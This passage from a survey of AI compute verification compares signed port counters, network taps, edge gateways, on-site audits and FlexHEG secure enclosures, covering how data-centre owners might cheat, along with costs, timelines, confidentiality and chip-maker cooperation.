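An owner who extracted a device's key could sign any total in that device's name. Separate keys for each device would limit the damage from a physical attack, because the owner would have to repeat it for every port, but a software flaw might let the owner attack all of them at once. Some flaws can't be fixed without replacing the hardware, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100 GPUs at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

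Ansari therefore recommends adapted counters for domestic regulation in the near term, where cloud providers cooperate, and enclosed hardware for international agreements.

### Taps inside the cluster

A network tap copies or records the traffic on a cable without relying on the devices at either end, so it can work even with untrusted chips. Its makers can design it for security instead of speed.

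Baker and colleagues compare two places for taps. The first is beside each chip, on its connections to memory or on NVLink. They judge this "very difficult" because these links carry terabytes per second, NVLink is proprietary, and manufacturers package the memory with the chip. The second is at the server level or higher, on NICs, InfiniBand connections or switches. This is less difficult because the links carry around 100 GB per second, their specifications are more open and their parts are easier to replace.

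Server-level taps would miss the traffic inside each server. The share of traffic that stays on NVLink, and so the size of this gap, varies widely between jobs.

A tap would also produce far too much data to keep. Baker and colleagues estimate that it would fill a 1-terabyte drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds, so they propose recording random samples, processing the data as it arrives, or both. Their protocol has four main steps:

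1. The owner and the verifier both inspect the taps, which go on the links of every accelerator or, failing that, of every server.
2. The taps record random samples of everything that enters or leaves, including the small programs that the GPUs run. Cameras, barriers and inspections help to rule out hidden connections.
3. On computers that both parties have secured, the verifier reruns a random sample of these programs to check that the GPU's instructions do what the owner claims.
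4. The verifier compares the samples with the owner's description of the job, to check that the cluster ran that job and nothing else.

Baker and colleagues call the last step, reliably checking the traffic against the declared code, an unsolved problem. The verifier could predict from the code what the traffic should contain, or try to reconstruct the code from the traffic.

Encryption is another obstacle because a tap on an encrypted link records only scrambled data. If the hardware allows it, the owner could disclose the keys to analysis computers under its own supervision. Alternatively, it could leave confidential computing off during normal operation.

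A tap that only counted bytes would avoid most of these problems. It would need almost no storage, and it could read packet lengths even if the contents were encrypted. The verifier could compare the tap's total with the port counters at both ends of the link, so the owner could no longer make the records agree by changing only those two counters. Baker and colleagues don't propose this device, because they want evidence of what the chips computed as well as how much data they sent.

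The proposals include no price or date. Keeping the margin of error small might require a tap for every AI chip, which would mean millions of devices. One tap per rack would be much cheaper but less precise.

### Hashing all traffic at the edge

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) instead proposes putting the tap at the edge of the data centre. A Secure Gateway Device would handle all traffic between the cluster and the outside world, and would send the verifier only hashes, from which nobody can practically recover the data.

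The owner has to keep the original traffic for as long as the agreement requires. At any later time, the verifier can pick a hash and demand the traffic it was computed from. That traffic goes to a secure facility, which checks that it matches the hash and complies with the rules. If the owner has deleted or changed the traffic, the check fails.

The owner needs to know that the device isn't leaking secrets, and the verifier needs to know that the hashes are genuine. The design doesn't require a processor that both sides trust. A passive splitter, a piece of optical fibre that divides the light in two, gives the owner a copy of everything sent to the verifier. The owner computes the same hashes and compares them. Further splitters let the verifier check the equipment the owner controls.

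The device also has to remove hidden messages. An owner could encode the results of a secret job in the timing of packets, or in parts of a packet that normally don't matter, such as padding or port numbers. The device rewrites those fields and sends the packets on a fixed schedule. Where a field needs a random value, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two so that neither side can choose the result.

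Cankaya and colleagues have tested the packet handling only in a Python simulation, which ran at about 39 megabits per second, roughly 2,600 times slower than the 100-gigabit links common at the edge of a data centre. They point to existing equipment that performs similar tasks at full speed, and they expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The complete design still needs testing in hardware.

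They also calculate what could still get past the gateway. Text from a language model varies slightly with the hardware that runs it, and an owner could hide about 0.1 bits in each token by exploiting this variation. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens per second could leak

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

This leak is enough to smuggle out a 1-terabyte model in under three days. The calculation assumes that the cluster runs at full capacity and that the owner controls all the output. If the owner had to make the model's output exactly reproducible, most of the leak would disappear.

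The gateway would miss the exchanges between GPUs in a training run inside one building, because the gradients never reach the edge. Its record would cover only the training data going in and the finished model coming out. The gateway would be more useful against a run split across several sites, because the gradients sent between sites would have to pass through it and the owner would have to account for them later. Cankaya and colleagues plan to describe taps for internal links in separate work.

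### Auditing the hashes on site

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a complete inspection system built around similar taps. Cankaya argues that totals are not enough, because a rule might allow only approved models or ban certain uses of them, and the total computation behind a model doesn't show whether the owner obeyed. The argument would apply to any traffic meter, since a byte count shows even less. Cankaya therefore wants evidence that identifies every run of a model.

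The taps would hash the traffic on the front-end network, which carries requests and answers. The owner would keep the data and list what each stretch of traffic contained. If the verifier challenged a sample, the data would go to an isolated set of computers inside the owner's data centre. The set would have at least three groups of computers, one trusted by the owner, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each group would repeat the declared computation, and a result would leave the set only if all the groups agreed.

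Cankaya gives two reasons for starting with the front-end network. First, the back-end links are much faster and therefore more expensive to tap, and the delay from rewriting packets would slow down the job. Second, back-end traffic consists of arrays of numbers, which mean little without the text or data that produced them.

For inference, the monitored unit could be a group of a few hundred accelerators that contains all the fast links between them. Training would need a boundary around the whole cluster, or taps on the back-end links. Those taps would probably have to sample the light at random. It isn't yet clear whether passive splitters work reliably at the high signalling speeds of these links. Amodo Design, an engineering company, is investigating this.

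Cankaya wants a system that can be deployed within weeks or months and costs less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 per cent. For 10,000 GPUs at $30,000 each, 1 per cent would be $3 million, or $300 per GPU. These are targets, not estimates for a finished design. Taps have been in commercial use for years, which makes the targets more plausible. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, used 60 devices to copy and timestamp traffic on its network in Frankfurt.

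The system depends on physical security around the whole site. Guards or sensors would have to monitor who enters, how the cables run and whether servers emit unexpected radio signals. A failed check would also be hard to interpret, because cheating, a software bug and a random memory error can all produce the same mismatch. Cankaya proposes that the parties test for common false alarms and agree on an investigation procedure in advance.

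### Measurement inside a sealed enclosure

Petrie and Aarne propose building the measurement into protected hardware, in a design they call flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG). A small "guarantee processor", whose design outsiders can inspect, would collect data about an accelerator and check it against agreed rules. A secure enclosure would protect the equipment from tampering. For verification, the enclosure would only need to show signs of tampering. To enforce limits on future use, it would also have to disable the accelerator when someone broke in.

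The processor could draw on memory, instructions, power use, network traffic and performance counters. The counters could supply the number of arithmetic operations and how much the links are used. The traffic shows which accelerators are working together, which matters because a single accelerator in a huge training run may seem to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication.

Petrie and Aarne combine these sources in a method for counting the operations that went into a trained model. Each accelerator keeps a list of how many operations were performed by each accelerator that could have influenced its data. It sends this list before any data it passes on, and the receiver keeps the highest count for each accelerator.

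Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. With a single running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000, counting its own operations twice. A list with a separate entry for each accelerator shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. For a million accelerators, the list takes up about 30 MB, which Petrie and Aarne consider small beside the gigabytes that such clusters exchange.

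An owner might try to restart the count by exporting a half-trained model and bringing it back disguised as training data. To prevent this, the system would log a hash of any outside data. It would accept the data only after an auditor vouched for it or after a delay, possibly of several months.

Where the traffic is measured matters because an owner could falsify any data that passes between the accelerator and the guarantee processor. For example, a monitoring device in a spare PCIe slot could read the accelerator's memory, but its requests would pass through several other components, and a sophisticated owner could return false data. Petrie and Aarne therefore prefer an "interlock", a component on the only path into and out of the accelerator. The enclosure makes it harder to add another path.

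An ordinary port counter also sits on the data path, but a FlexHEG device would count, check and sign before anything left the enclosure.

The NIC is a promising place for an interlock because it already carries the traffic between servers and because owners can replace it with another company's card. Amazon uses its own NICs as a security boundary between customers. But a NIC doesn't carry NVLink traffic, so the enclosure would have to surround all the GPUs that share NVLinks, which could be a whole rack. The system would then count only the traffic between enclosures, and staff couldn't repair one failed part without breaking the seal.

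Petrie and Aarne suggest that an extra cost of 1 to 2 per cent would be acceptable in typical cases, and 5 per cent if regulation required it. They roughly estimate that encrypting all NVLink traffic on an H100 would take about 3 per cent of the chip's computing power. Their timetable for hardware built into accelerators is 3.7 to 7.9 years, made up of 1 to 4 years to change the leading designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips are no longer useful for the most advanced models. Equipment added to existing accelerators should take less time, but they give no figure.

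Ansari's survey reaches a similar conclusion about timing, citing an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development by leading chip companies, followed by 4 more years for wide deployment. It rates on-chip metering as "requires R&D", the third of four readiness levels, above only ideas that Ansari considers speculative. This rating means that metering is technically plausible but lacks a working prototype. Petrie and Aarne mention a FlexHEG prototype, but it measures power, not traffic.

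Ansari warns that chip production may become less concentrated during those years, which would make it harder to require such hardware everywhere. The enclosure is also unproven against the most capable attackers. Petrie and Aarne think states could probably break into the best current ones, although they can't estimate the cost per device. An enclosure for AI chips would also have to let out as much as 1,200 watts of heat per chip.

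### What the verifier would learn

The proposals produce different kinds of record, and the verifier wouldn't necessarily see all of each record.

| Proposal | Record | What the verifier receives | Time to deploy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed port counters | bytes per port and number of restarts | the totals | no estimate, but firmware changes are among the fastest | lowest of the on-chip designs |
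| Taps inside the cluster (Baker and colleagues) | random samples of traffic | results of an analysis on secured computers | no estimate | up to one tap per chip |
| Gateway at the edge (Cankaya and colleagues) | all traffic in and out | hashes, then audit results | a few months for a demonstration | a small team for those months |
| On-site audit (Cankaya) | front-end traffic and the owner's description of it | hashes, then audit results | target of weeks or months | target below 10 per cent of the hardware |
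| FlexHEG | operations and the data flows between accelerators | a signed certificate | 3.7 to 7.9 years if built into chips | target of 1 to 2 per cent |

A counter total is the easiest record to produce but requires the most interpretation. A verifier with signed counters would know that a port sent 90,000 GB, but would still need the owner's description of the job to relate that figure to a model. The verifier could use traffic samples to detect a false description if someone solved the problem of analysing them. A FlexHEG certificate could confirm a specific claim, such as that a model took fewer operations than an agreed limit, so the verifier would not have to infer this from byte counts.

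### Confidentiality

AI companies treat their models, data and training methods as trade secrets, and governments may treat some of them as military secrets. Even a byte total can reveal some of these secrets. In the eight-GPU example, a reader who knows the number of GPUs and the ring method can calculate from the 448 MB each GPU sends that the gradients occupy 256 MB. At two bytes per parameter, the model has about 128 million parameters. Frequent readings reveal more, as Liu and colleagues' work at Alibaba Cloud showed.

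Less frequent readings would hide much of this. A signed daily total doesn't show the timing of traffic within the day or the number of updates. But the verifier would also lose the patterns that could help distinguish training from other traffic.

Taps raise a more serious concern because a rival state's equipment would handle the data itself. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a tap could contain hidden functions for espionage or sabotage. They propose that all parties use the same simple, published design, take apart a random sample of the taps and physically limit what the taps can send.

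Cankaya goes further by not letting confidential data leave the owner's site, even in encrypted form. Only hashes and short audit results would leave, and the owner would see an exact copy of both. A malicious computer in the audit could still leak information by deliberately causing a disagreement, since the resulting failure would send one bit to the verifier. Cankaya proposes limiting such failures, because even a few bits could matter when the computers have access to model weights and customer data.

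With FlexHEG, the check would happen next to the accelerator. The guarantee processor would sign a statement that the job met the rule, and the owner could decide whether to share it. For simpler systems that keep detailed logs, Petrie and Aarne suggest either leaving the logs on site unless there is an incident, as with an aircraft's flight recorder, or releasing them after a delay, when the methods are no longer new.

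Automatic checks don't fully remove the problem, because they can flag an innocent job. The owner might then have to reveal the job to clear it. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the owner could instead reproduce the false alarm with a different, harmless job.

### Cooperation from chip makers

Signed counters and built-in FlexHEG hardware both need help from the chip's manufacturer. NVIDIA presents its commercial fleet monitoring service as opt-in, but a meter for an international agreement could not let the owner opt out. NVIDIA's description of that service is not a position on compulsory metering.

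Commercial incentives may also slow the work. Security fixes can delay a product, and a hardware security expert told Baker and colleagues that it is "very difficult" to convince chip companies to give up performance for security. Baker and colleagues add that manufacturers rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their designs, and they quote NVIDIA as saying it had no bug bounty program, which would pay outsiders for finding flaws.

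Companies other than NVIDIA could build taps for Ethernet and InfiniBand cables, or replace a NIC, without redesigning the accelerator. They have far fewer options with NVLink, because its connections are part of NVIDIA's own chips and boards. In practice, NVIDIA would have to provide any signed count of NVLink traffic.
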